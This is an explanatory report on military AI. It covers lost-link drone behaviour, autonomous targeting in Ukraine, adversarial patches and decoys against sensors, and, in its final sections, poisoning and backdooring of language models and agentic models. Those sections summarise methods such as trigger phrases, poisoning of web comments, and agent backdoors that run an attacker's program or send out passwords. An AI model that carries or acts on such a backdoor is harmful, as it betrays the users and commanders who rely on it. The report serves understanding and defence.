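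The most serious loss may be the recall order. Suppose headquarters realises that the truck is an ambulance, orders the drone back and hears nothing. The drone may not have received the order, or it may have obeyed and its reply was lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem, and have proved that no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree. The commander may have to decide whether to warn people about an attack without knowing if the drone has turned round.

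### Choosing a lost-link behaviour

Lost-link behaviour is what engineers program an uncrewed system to do when it loses contact with its operator. Since an opponent can cause that loss, each behaviour also gives the opponent a way to influence the system.

| Behaviour | What remains of human control | What an opponent gains by triggering it |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Nobody can redirect the drone, but it uses no force | Ends the mission and may reveal the base |
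| Land | The drone stops, perhaps somewhere the operator would not have chosen | May capture the aircraft, its data and its model |
| Loiter | The operator can resume control if the link recovers | Keeps the drone in a predictable place until it runs out of power or someone shoots it down |
| Continue to a chosen target | A person chose the target but can no longer cancel the attack | Cannot stop the attack, but can prevent a correction or recall |
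| Search for a new target | A person set the area and the kinds of target, but software picks the object | Removes supervision and can exploit the software's mistakes |

Returning to base when jammed is usually the cautious choice for an unarmed drone over friendly territory, but it lets an opponent send the drone home just by jamming it. If the opponent is also spoofing its position, the drone may head for the wrong place. Landing limits the damage over an empty field but not over a town, and the opponent may capture the drone intact. A common compromise is to loiter for a few minutes, try a backup channel and then return, though an opponent who learns the timings can plan around them.

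The effect of jamming on an armed drone depends largely on how long the operator's permission to attack lasts. Designers can require the operator to renew it every minute, in which case jamming stops the attack, or let it stand until the operator cancels it, in which case jamming prevents the cancellation. Directive 3000.09 allows either approach. Renewal suits a target near civilians, where a missed attack does less harm than a mistaken one. Standing permission makes more sense against a warship on the open sea, although jamming could still block news of a ceasefire.

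Armies have long had to prepare soldiers for times when orders don't arrive, so a commander explains the purpose of an operation, known as the commander's intent, to help subordinates act sensibly on their own. Matthew Corbett applies the idea to uncrewed systems in a collection from the Modern War Institute (2026). It is hard to apply because an object detector has only the categories its developers trained it on, whereas a lieutenant ordered to stop vehicles on a road will understand, without being told, that the commander didn't mean the school bus.

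### Jamming and onboard guidance in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets, according to Hindustan Times. It is hard to say how many, because a pilot who loses the video feed often can't tell whether the cause was jamming, gunfire, a fault or a hill blocking the signal.

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone attacks from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent, because the drone no longer needs constant manual control and a stable link. At those rates, an attacker would need on average five to ten drones per hit without autonomous navigation and fewer than two with it. This roughly agrees with CSIS's separate statement that units can often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

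These figures are useful but uncertain. They come from a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology. Success can mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of a target. CSIS also says that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, but the quoted ranges imply 3.5 to eight times. The failures at the lower rate include poor flying, so 80 to 90 percent is not the share of drones lost to jamming.

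Most of the guidance now in use is only partly autonomous. In last-mile guidance, an operator finds and designates a target, and the software steers the drone for the final seconds, even if the link is lost. CSIS reports that target-recognition ranges have grown from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat and 2 km in ideal conditions. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 1 km in 36 seconds.

That is enough to defeat a weak jammer on the target vehicle, but not necessarily a stronger one. In the earlier example, the drone lost contact 6 km from the jammer. If the target is beside the jammer and the drone can recognise it only from 1 km away, the drone has to fly 5 km without contact first. Last-mile guidance doesn't help over that distance, so the drone has to navigate alone and then find the target without an operator confirming that it has the right one. Stronger jamming therefore pushes designers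 towards software that chooses the target itself instead of following a person's choice.

Cost is another reason to add guidance modules to drones. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says that its module makes a drone two to five times more likely to hit its target and adds 10 to 20 percent to the drone's cost. If that is true, each hit costs 40 to 78 percent less. The company has an obvious interest in reporting a high number, but even if the module added 20 percent to the cost, it would be worth buying as long as it improved the hit rate by just over 20 percent.

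Adoption of AI in drones has grown quickly from a small base. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones in all. In September 2026, according to Hindustan Times, Ukraine's defence ministry claimed a tenfold rise since January in successful strikes with AI guidance, though the scale of that increase is hard to judge without the starting number. In the ministry's tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 m and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry says a person still decides when to use the technology.

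Trench Art, a site that follows the war, claims that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem for Ukrainian drone units. It says the technology came into large-scale use in 2025 for short-range quadcopters and in 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), which studied the US military, found that drone autonomy still needs significant pilot involvement. Both can be right, because a pilot who no longer needs a link for the last kilometre may still have to do everything before that point.

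Fibre-optic control is another way to resist jamming. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable that carries commands and video, so the operator keeps full control and a clear picture, and the drone emits no detectable radio signal. Its range depends on the length of the cable, which adds weight and can snag or break. Russia was the first to use these drones on a large scale. They were part of a campaign against Ukrainian supply lines that, according to ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, likely helped Russian forces advance near Pokrovsk and Hulyaipole. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Russia is testing a fibre-optic Molniya, which could fly much further on a cable than small quadcopters have. An army facing heavy jamming can therefore use fibre-optic drones instead of autonomous ones,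 at least for targets within the cable's reach.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, about six Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The station was 14 km from the front line. One of them struck an apartment block where people had taken shelter, and the blast fatally injured three people: Roman Karpiy, who was 48, Oleksiy Svirin, who was 41, and Tetiana Bubynets, a student aged 19.

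The New York Times published the main investigation on 24 August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out its evidence. Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined wreckage from the fatal drone and from other Molniyas. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The computers were not encrypted, so the experts could read the stored terrain images and the code listing the kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack.

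The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio. But a fibre-optic drone would also lack both, so the main evidence for autonomy is the computer, the images and the code. Together, these make it likely that the drone could fly to an area and select an object without help. Earlier reports also support this. Levytska (2026), in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, quoted a warning from Beskrestnov about these drones on 3 July, three days before there were any deaths to explain.

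It is less certain what the software did on this flight. The operators chose the petrol station, and investigators believe that the drone then picked its final target there, most likely propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* says that the drone failed to clear the apartment building on its approach. The immediate cause of the deaths therefore seems to have been a failure to avoid an obstacle after people had sent the drone to a petrol station in a city, so the strike is not a clear example of AI mistaking a civilian object for a military one.

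Independent checking of the evidence was also limited. Ukrainian officials, who are on one side of the war, supplied most of it. They showed Times reporters the wreckage of two other drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed an Nvidia module in each. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three. Beskrestnov's broader figures also warrant caution. He told Radio NV that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month, while Euromaidan Press puts Russian launches in the Zaporizhzhia direction at up to ten a day, or about 300 a month. Reaching his total would take around 100 equally busy sectors.

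If the account is right, the drone meets Directive 3000.09's definition of an autonomous weapon. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Such weapons had probably killed people before. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer described a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. The operators sent ten quadcopters towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died.

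### The price of planning for disconnection

Daniels argues for presuming poor connectivity or none, partly because overestimating connectivity is worse than underestimating it. A force that prepares for jamming and meets none has wasted some money and training, but one that relies on a steady connection and loses it may find its drones, sensors and planning software failing together in the middle of a battle.

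He treats buying AI for these conditions and teaching people to use it responsibly as separate problems. In his view, the technology is advancing faster than the rules on authority, the testing and the training, and adversaries will target that gap. He wants the Pentagon to settle who has authority over an AI system throughout its life, to pass soldiers' experience back to manufacturers faster, and to test AI against battlefield conditions absent from its training. He also wants military education to give soldiers "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt". Several companies supported the report, including the defence contractor Leidos and the AI firms Primer AI and Latent AI, though the Atlantic Council says it keeps control of the content.

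The evidence from Ukraine supports his presumption, at least for small drones near a front line. A large American aircraft with directional antennas and several kinds of link might withstand jamming better. A more ambitious argument in War on the Rocks is that true autonomy cannot depend on outside connectivity at all, and that within five years the armed forces should aspire to systems that determine their own missions. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that autonomy is useful even when the link works, because software can process information faster than people and so help a force decide and act before its opponent.

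The main objection to onboard autonomy is that it trades a communications risk for a targeting risk. In a hypothetical attack by 100 armed drones, 80 lose their links. If those 80 return home, and the operators of the other 20 choose the wrong target 2 percent of the time, the force can expect 19.6 correct strikes and 0.4 wrong ones. If the 80 instead carry on and select their own targets, with an error rate of 10 percent, the totals become 91.6 correct strikes and 8.4 wrong ones. Correct strikes rise almost fivefold, but wrong strikes rise 21-fold. These error rates are invented, and the real ones would depend on the target, the weather and the opponent, but they are unlikely to be negligible. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute said that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to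 gain an advantage* (2026).

A commander whose troops are under attack might reasonably accept that trade on an empty stretch of front line. It would be much harder to justify in a city, or along the border where the reconnaissance drone patrols. The opponent controls the jammer, so it can also choose when and where the drones switch to their less reliable mode.

Accepting Daniels's presumption doesn't require accepting the whole trade. The improvement CSIS reports came from drones that navigated by themselves while people still decided when to attack, so it is evidence for autonomous navigation but not for autonomous target selection. A force could plan for disconnection by giving its drones good onboard navigation, a low-data channel for recall orders, fibre-optic control at short range, and permission to continue only against a target a person has chosen. It would lose some attacks that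 a self-targeting drone might have completed, particularly against moving targets.

A drone that flies without radio depends far more on its camera. Tom's Hardware reports that defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to disrupt the image recognition of drones they can no longer jam.

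## How an opponent can deceive AI sensors

The plastic sheeting in Zaporizhzhia is a cheap attempt to confuse a drone's image recognition. For more than a decade, researchers have also worked on a more precise method, in which they calculate how to alter an image, or an object in front of the camera, so that a model misreads it. They call the altered input an adversarial example. A threat model has to cover both approaches, though opponents are often more likely to use the cheap one.

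### How an adversarial example works

To train a network, an algorithm needs a number for how wrong each answer is, called the loss. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the border drone's classifier gives "truck" 94 percent for a picture of a truck, the loss is about 0.06. If it gives 5 percent, the loss is about 3. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss over many pictures. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts one picture to raise it:

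maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label, f is the model, L is the loss and δ is the attacker's change. The condition limits the change in each pixel value to at most ε, so a person may notice nothing. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) calls such changes "nearly worst-case distortions".

The attacker can find δ with the same calculus that training uses. The gradient of the loss shows whether slightly increasing each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

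Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A colour picture 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose each number moves the gap between the "truck" and "tank" scores up or down with a weight of 0.002, and the attacker shifts each number by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every shift narrows the gap, it shrinks by 150,528 × 0.002 × 0.01, or about 3, enough to erase the lead of 4 to 1 that "truck" had in the earlier example. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the gap by less than 0.01. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but over small changes they often behave enough like one for the attack to work.

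Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the weakness in 2014. Early attacks altered digital files, so the attacker had to get between the camera and the model. An attacker with that access to the border drone could simply delete the truck from the picture. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that adversaries usually have much easier access to objects in the world. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and found that they could still fool a classifier. By 2018, other researchers had made a network read a stop sign with stickers on it as a speed limit sign, and had 3D-printed a turtle that a network classified as a rifle.

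### Patterns that have to work outdoors

A printed pattern has to survive the printer, the camera and changes in angle, distance and light. *AdvScene* (2026) describes the usual approach, expectation over transformation, which optimises one pattern over many simulated views. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, give a formula that, for an attacker who wants to hide something, amounts to:

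minimise E[S(f(A(x, p, t)))] + λ TV(p) over p

Here p is the pattern, and A places it in scene x after a transformation t, such as a rotation. S is the detector's confidence that the object is there, and E is the average over all scenes and transformations. TV, or total variation, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

An attack is much less likely to succeed if it has to work in every view. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tested roof decals in simulated aerial images against a model that labels each pixel as vehicle or background. Printable decals designed separately for each of 24 pictures succeeded in all 24, while a single decal designed for every vehicle and view succeeded in only 42 percent of them.

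The decal also became less effective as the camera's height increased. If one pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground, a decal 2 m wide spans about 36 pixels, but from twice the height it spans about 18, and its finer details blur together. With the camera nearly overhead, the success rate fell from 69 percent at 19–30 m to 18 percent at 30–40 m and 4 percent at 50–63 m. The decal never worked when viewed from more than 60 degrees off the vertical.

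Shrestha and colleagues also tested an ordinary decal the same size as the optimised one. The optimised decal did better by at most 2.6 percentage points against four object detectors, so much of its apparent success came from covering part of the vehicle. They then put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles. None of the 21 attacks within the simulated range of heights succeeded, but with so few attempts the true success rate could still be as high as 13 percent, which is consistent with the 12 percent predicted in simulation.

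Results with full-sized cars look more favourable to the attacker. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report that printed patterns cut a detector's confidence to between 20 and 75 percent of its normal level in footage from about 40 m and 60 m up. If the detector normally scores a car at 0.9 and ignores anything below 0.5, the strongest effect would hide the car but the weakest would not. Patterns on the ground around the car worked best in simulation, but patterns on the roof worked better outdoors. The patterns' designers had full knowledge of the detector. Woo and Lee's table of outdoor results also cites a 2022 paper by Andrew Du and colleagues, so these results may not be new evidence.

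Thermal cameras can be deceived too, but because they record heat, an attacker needs materials that block or emit it. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) put insulating patches in a calculated layout inside a coat that looks ordinary to the eye. Volunteers wearing it evaded a detector in 80 percent of indoor images and 77 percent of outdoor ones, compared with 27 and 23 percent when the same number of patches were placed at random. The evasion rate fell quickly when the camera was more than 8 m away, and dropped by about 20 percentage points when volunteers crossed their arms.

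Other teams report longer ranges. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (Yong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) claims over 88 percent success beyond 25 m, and *CDUPatch* (2025) gives a pattern for vehicles an effective range of 10–100 m. By contrast, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) treats 1–1.5 m as a moderate distance. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) calls the performance of physical attacks erratic.

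By comparison, CSIS put the average recognition range of Ukraine's guided drones in combat at 1 km. A zoom lens at 1 km can give a target as many pixels as a wide lens at 50 m, so distance alone doesn't determine whether the pattern works. But the longer the approach, the more views the pattern has to work in. A text on military AI on the Lifeboat Foundation's website points out that researchers also control their tests far more closely than anyone could control a battlefield.

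### Attacking a model the opponent doesn't have

An opponent without access to the drone's classifier can design a pattern to fool a substitute model. The pattern will often fool the drone's classifier too, at least to some extent, because networks trained on similar pictures tend to rely on similar features. The substitute might be a public model or a network that the attacker has trained to imitate the target's responses. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes an early vehicle camouflage designed with such an imitation. The attackers repeatedly improved the imitation, then searched for the camouflage that most reduced the imitation's detection score.

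An attack designed against one model often fails against others. In simulation, Zhu and colleagues tested a clothing pattern designed against one detector on nine others. It succeeded 26 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent against the original. When they designed a pattern against three detectors at once, its success rate against the same nine rose to between 70 and 81 percent. Keeping the model secret therefore helps the defender less if the opponent has several good substitutes to design against.

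It is also hard to predict which models will be vulnerable. The roof decal that Shrestha and colleagues designed succeeded about 15 percent of the time against the pixel-labelling model it targeted. Its success rate was 2 percent against a larger version of the same model and 78 percent against a model with a different architecture, although they flag an anomaly in that model's results. An opponent who can't test a pattern on the real system won't know which of these outcomes to expect.

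Capturing a drone removes much of that uncertainty, and so does the use of well-known software such as the YOLOv5 model on Molniya drones. Frequent retraining restores some of the uncertainty.

### Decoys, camouflage and false radar returns

Armies have cheaper ways to deceive a sensor, such as decoys. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had deployed wooden replicas of American rocket launchers. Building them required no knowledge of Russian software. According to Ukrainian officials, who had an interest in publicizing a success, the replicas drew at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks.

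Ordinary objects can also disrupt image recognition. In 2023 Russia began laying car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, which some observers interpreted as protection against drones. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres make it difficult for many computer-vision models to identify a plane. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test in which an AI system trained to detect people failed to detect any of the eight US Marines who tried to approach it. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree.

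Human review is a better defence against adversarial patterns than against decoys. A person would spot the Marines under the box, and probably a brightly patterned decal on a truck, but a good wooden rocket launcher can deceive an analyst as well as a classifier.

Radar images are harder for people to check than photographs. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along a flight path into a picture of the ground, and it works through cloud and at night. Metal corner reflectors send radar waves back towards their source, so even a small one can produce a large echo, and armed forces have long used them to create false targets. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) calculates where to place reflectors on and around a vehicle so that a classifier misidentifies it. In simulation, four reflectors fooled the classifier 69 percent of the time when the attacker knew the model but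 not the radar's viewing angle. The paper reports that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on this kind of radar.

Whether a sophisticated attack is worth an opponent's effort depends on the alternatives. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that anyone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or take it down. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines eight supposedly real-world attacks and considers whether the attacker would have had an easier way to achieve the same goal. For a convoy that needs to hide for an hour, the easier way may be smoke, netting or a cloudy night.

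Calculated patterns make more sense for vehicles that must keep moving in the open, especially if the opponent has captured the model it needs to fool. Applying them can add very little cost, because an army has to paint its vehicles anyway, and the cost of designing a pattern would be trivial if it worked against a model installed on thousands of drones. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) generates patterns from a fixed set of colours, much like existing camouflage, and offers them as a red-team tool. An analyst should still test decoys and concealment first, since almost any opponent can use them.

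### What a second sensor is worth

A force can reduce false alarms by requiring two sensors to agree. Suppose the border drone's camera and a radar on the ground each report a vehicle on an empty road in 1 percent of checks. If their errors are independent, the probability that both are wrong is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. That is 10 false reports in 100,000 checks, compared with 1,000 for either sensor alone.

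Errors often have a common cause. Suppose two sensors each give a false alarm in 1 percent of checks, and 10 percent of those false alarms come from something that fools both, such as a metal decoy the size of a truck. The shared cause then produces a joint false alarm in 0.1 percent of checks. The other errors, 0.9 percent for each sensor, are independent and coincide with probability 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008 percent. The total is about 0.11 percent, 11 times the 0.01 percent expected if all the errors were independent. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Halving the independent errors would only lower the total to about 0.10 percent, so looking for the shared cause is far more useful.

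If the opponent jams the link that carries the radar's reports, the drone has to rely on its camera alone. The false-alarm rate goes back to 1 percent, 100 times the rate for two independent sensors, although the radar and the camera both still work. The drone could be programmed to report nothing without confirmation, but then jamming would stop all its reports.

Requiring agreement also makes it easier to hide. If each sensor independently misses 10 percent of real vehicles, the choice of rule has a large effect:

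| Rule for reporting a vehicle | False alarm on an empty road | Real vehicle missed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 10% |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 0.01% | 19% |
| Both must agree, 10% of false alarms share a cause | 0.11% | 19% |
| Either is enough, independent errors | 1.99% | 1% |

Under the "both must agree" rule, an opponent has to fool both sensors to make the drone report a convoy that isn't there, but only one to hide a real convoy. The better rule therefore depends on which mistake would do more harm. Near a tense border, a false report of an attack might be worse than a missed truck, while commanders of a base under drone attack may prefer to hear every alarm.

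The calculation shows how much protection depends on the two sensors' errors being independent. Its percentages describe errors in ordinary conditions, and both sensors may do much worse when an opponent is trying to deceive them.

A lost link also cuts the drone off from the operator and the headquarters records that might have exposed a decoy. An opponent can exploit this by placing decoys in advance and jamming only when the drones approach.

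### What the defences achieve

Adversarial training adds examples altered by an attack, with their correct labels, to the training data. Zhu and colleagues found that it reduced the success of their simulated clothing attack from 86 to 75 percent, the best result of the nine defences they tried. When they trained on pictures with randomly placed patches, raising the share of these pictures from one in ten to two in ten lowered the detector's precision on ordinary images by more than 10 percent. Realistic attacks are also slow to generate. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that they took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long as unrealistic ones.

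Other defences try to find a suspicious patch and remove it before the detector processes the image. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences on 94,000 images with 94 types of patch. They used average precision, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed people and false detections. Without a defence, the detectors they attacked averaged 31. NutNet, the best defence overall, raised this to 77. PAD raised it to 76 but took about 30 seconds per image, long enough for a drone at 100 km/h to fly more than 800 m. In physical tests, PAD sometimes mistook people for patches. Most defences also helped little against patches that looked like natural pictures, though those patches did less damage even without a defence.

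A defence can lose its benefit once an attacker knows about it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked seven published defences. They argued that a convincing test should at least tell the attacker the model's design and training method and allow the attacker to query the model. Zheng and colleagues found that many recent defences can still be defeated by attackers who know about them, although PAD held up relatively well.

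DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in 2019 to address this problem. The programme sought defences that would work against many attacks, including new ones, and better ways to test them. Its researchers produced a virtual testbed called Armory, contributed to an open-source toolbox of attacks and defences, and released APRICOT, a set of 1,011 photographs showing 60 printed patches. GARD made defences easier to compare but did not produce a general guarantee of robustness.

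Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no change of a stated kind and size can alter the model's answer. ObjectSeeker, a certified method, repeatedly hides different parts of the picture so that at least some versions leave out the patch. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, it raised one detector's average precision against a single patch from 32 to 69, while NutNet, which offers no proof, reached 87. The computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches, and its guarantee no longer holds if the real patch is larger than the proof assumes. No such proof covers a decoy such as a wooden rocket launcher, because the picture itself is unaltered.

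Combining different kinds of sensor helps against both patterns and decoys. Shaza Arif, writing in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, recommends independent types of sensor so that an attack on one does not disable the whole system. Physics gives this some support, because hot or cold materials cannot directly reproduce a visible pattern's texture for an infrared camera, as *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains. But *CDUPatch* used a single patch against detectors that combine visible and infrared images, so two cameras don't guarantee independence. Radar might add more, but it would also require extra weight, power and money, which are all limited on a drone.

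If a border drone's classifier mislabels a combine harvester as a truck, a separate check could help by measuring how far the image is from the training data and flagging it if the distance is too great. But war produces many unfamiliar images. Suppose the check catches 90 percent of manipulated images, wrongly flags 5 percent of unmanipulated ones, and one image in 1,000 is manipulated. In 100,000 images, it will flag 90 manipulated ones and 4,995 unmanipulated ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its warnings will be correct.

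An analyst with a working link could review those warnings, but a disconnected drone has to follow a preset rule. If the rule is not to attack whenever an image looks strange, the drone is less likely to hit a school bus, but an opponent can protect a real target by making it look strange, perhaps with plastic sheeting.

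## Corrupting the data, models and documents behind military decisions

An opponent can interfere with how the drone's pictures are processed without touching its camera. Armed forces train models on stored images, buy other models from outside companies, and use software that draws on reports and web pages to make recommendations. Someone who corrupts any of these images, models or documents can influence a commander from far away.

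### From a photograph to a ranked list

Suppose the border drone photographs four trucks outside a farm. Its classifier labels them, and the report goes to a headquarters, where a decision-support system combines it with other material. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, such a system merges intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and civilians' social media posts about unusual movement. It then ranks possible targets and gives a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. If the target is about to move, the analyst can limit the options to forces already in place, and the software may then propose a weapon with a larger blast radius.

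The opponent could have interfered at several points. Months before the flight, someone could have corrupted the images used to train the classifier, or supplied the headquarters with a language model that contains hidden behaviour. On the day, the opponent could park decoys at the farm or post false reports of troops there. Some of the posts could contain text meant for the software rather than human readers. A false update could replace a good model with a bad one. The commander sees only the ranked list, which may look the same in every case.

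### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. If someone labels thousands of trucks as buses, the classifier gets worse at recognising trucks in general, and ordinary testing should reveal the problem. A backdoor is harder to find because it changes the model's behaviour only when a chosen trigger is present. A classifier might learn to call a truck a bus only if the truck has a yellow square on its roof, and still score 95 percent on test pictures that contain no yellow squares.

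Language models are vulnerable to poisoning because they learn from more web text than anyone could read. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1 percent, which would make larger models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, which in the standard runs contained about 20 tokens (fragments of text) per weight.

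Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. To test whether a model had learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, the team measured the perplexity of its output (*e* raised to the average loss per token), which is high for random text. A rise of 50 meant the output was noticeably nonsensical. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough to teach the association. The 250 documents worked equally well on the smallest and largest models, though they made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

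This is a good reason not to assume that a large training set dilutes an attack, but it is much less informative about whether an opponent could control a targeting recommendation. An officer would report a page of random words as a fault, so an opponent would probably want a believable list with the wrong target at the top. Souly and colleagues don't know whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The opponent would also have to get the trigger into the system's input at the right moment.

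Planting the documents is feasible but takes work. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment on a public web page ends up in training data. They found comments on 3.4 percent of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the comments they inserted, and 5.5 percent of those survived the filters:

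0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to comment on about 190,000 pages, which automated commenting software could do. The team simulated the comments to avoid harming real sites and used one openly published set of filters. A company with stricter filters might let fewer through.

### Backdoors that survive further training

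The evidence on whether the effects of poisoned data survive post-training is mixed. Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose of this text, their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Post-training on clean examples reduced the difference to 2.6 points. Smaller models kept more of the bias.

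Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite pattern when the poison taught a specific action. They trained models to operate a computer by issuing commands. The poisoned text taught the models to download and run an attacker's program when a file path contained a certain company's name. After clean post-training, the model with 4 billion weights did so for 92.7 percent of test requests, compared with 51.9 percent for the 1.7-billion-weight model and 13.1 percent for the 0.6-billion-weight model. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

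Those percentages count a request as a success for the attacker if the command appears in any of 32 tries. If the tries were independent, a trigger that worked only 8 percent of the time would have a 93 percent chance of working at least once. This is a fair measure for software that runs all day, but it overstates the danger to a single decision. The main result also used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly's team needed. With 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the success rate was 1.4 percent in a single training run.

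The two studies may be compatible. Post-training includes many ordinary questions, which could correct a general preference. It is unlikely to include the trigger, so the hidden rule may remain. Hu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Both teams tested only models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Models from a supplier

Poisoning is easier for whoever supplies the model. Military software may rely on a commercial product. Anthropic's language model Claude, for instance, is reportedly part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways. Armed forces that use such a product didn't choose its training data and may be unable to inspect it.

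In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave three programming models a backdoor that sent stored passwords to an outsider, then trained them on clean examples, as a customer unaware of the backdoor would. This reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100 percent to between 7 and 20 percent, depending on the model. A further stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, made almost no difference. When the supplier had built the backdoor to last, it still worked 76 percent of the time on the model with 7 billion weights. Each rate comes from only 100 tests, but the gap between 20 and 76 percent is too large to be chance.

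A buyer may not know who first trained a model. Zhan and colleagues mention that Composer 2, from the American coding company Cursor, began as Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Congress's ban on Chinese AI in the Pentagon can only work if sellers disclose which models their products were built from. Each company in the supply chain could add a backdoor or unknowingly pass one on.

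Malicious code in a model's files, one of the threats Congress named, is a separate problem from a backdoor in the model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that conventional malware scanners are the first defence against such code, but they don't help with a backdoor in the weights.

Microsoft has built a scanner to detect backdoored models. Such models tend to reproduce fragments of the data that poisoned them, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner extracts these fragments and tests whether any of them produces signs of a backdoor, such as unusually predictable output. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as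 high as about 20 percent.

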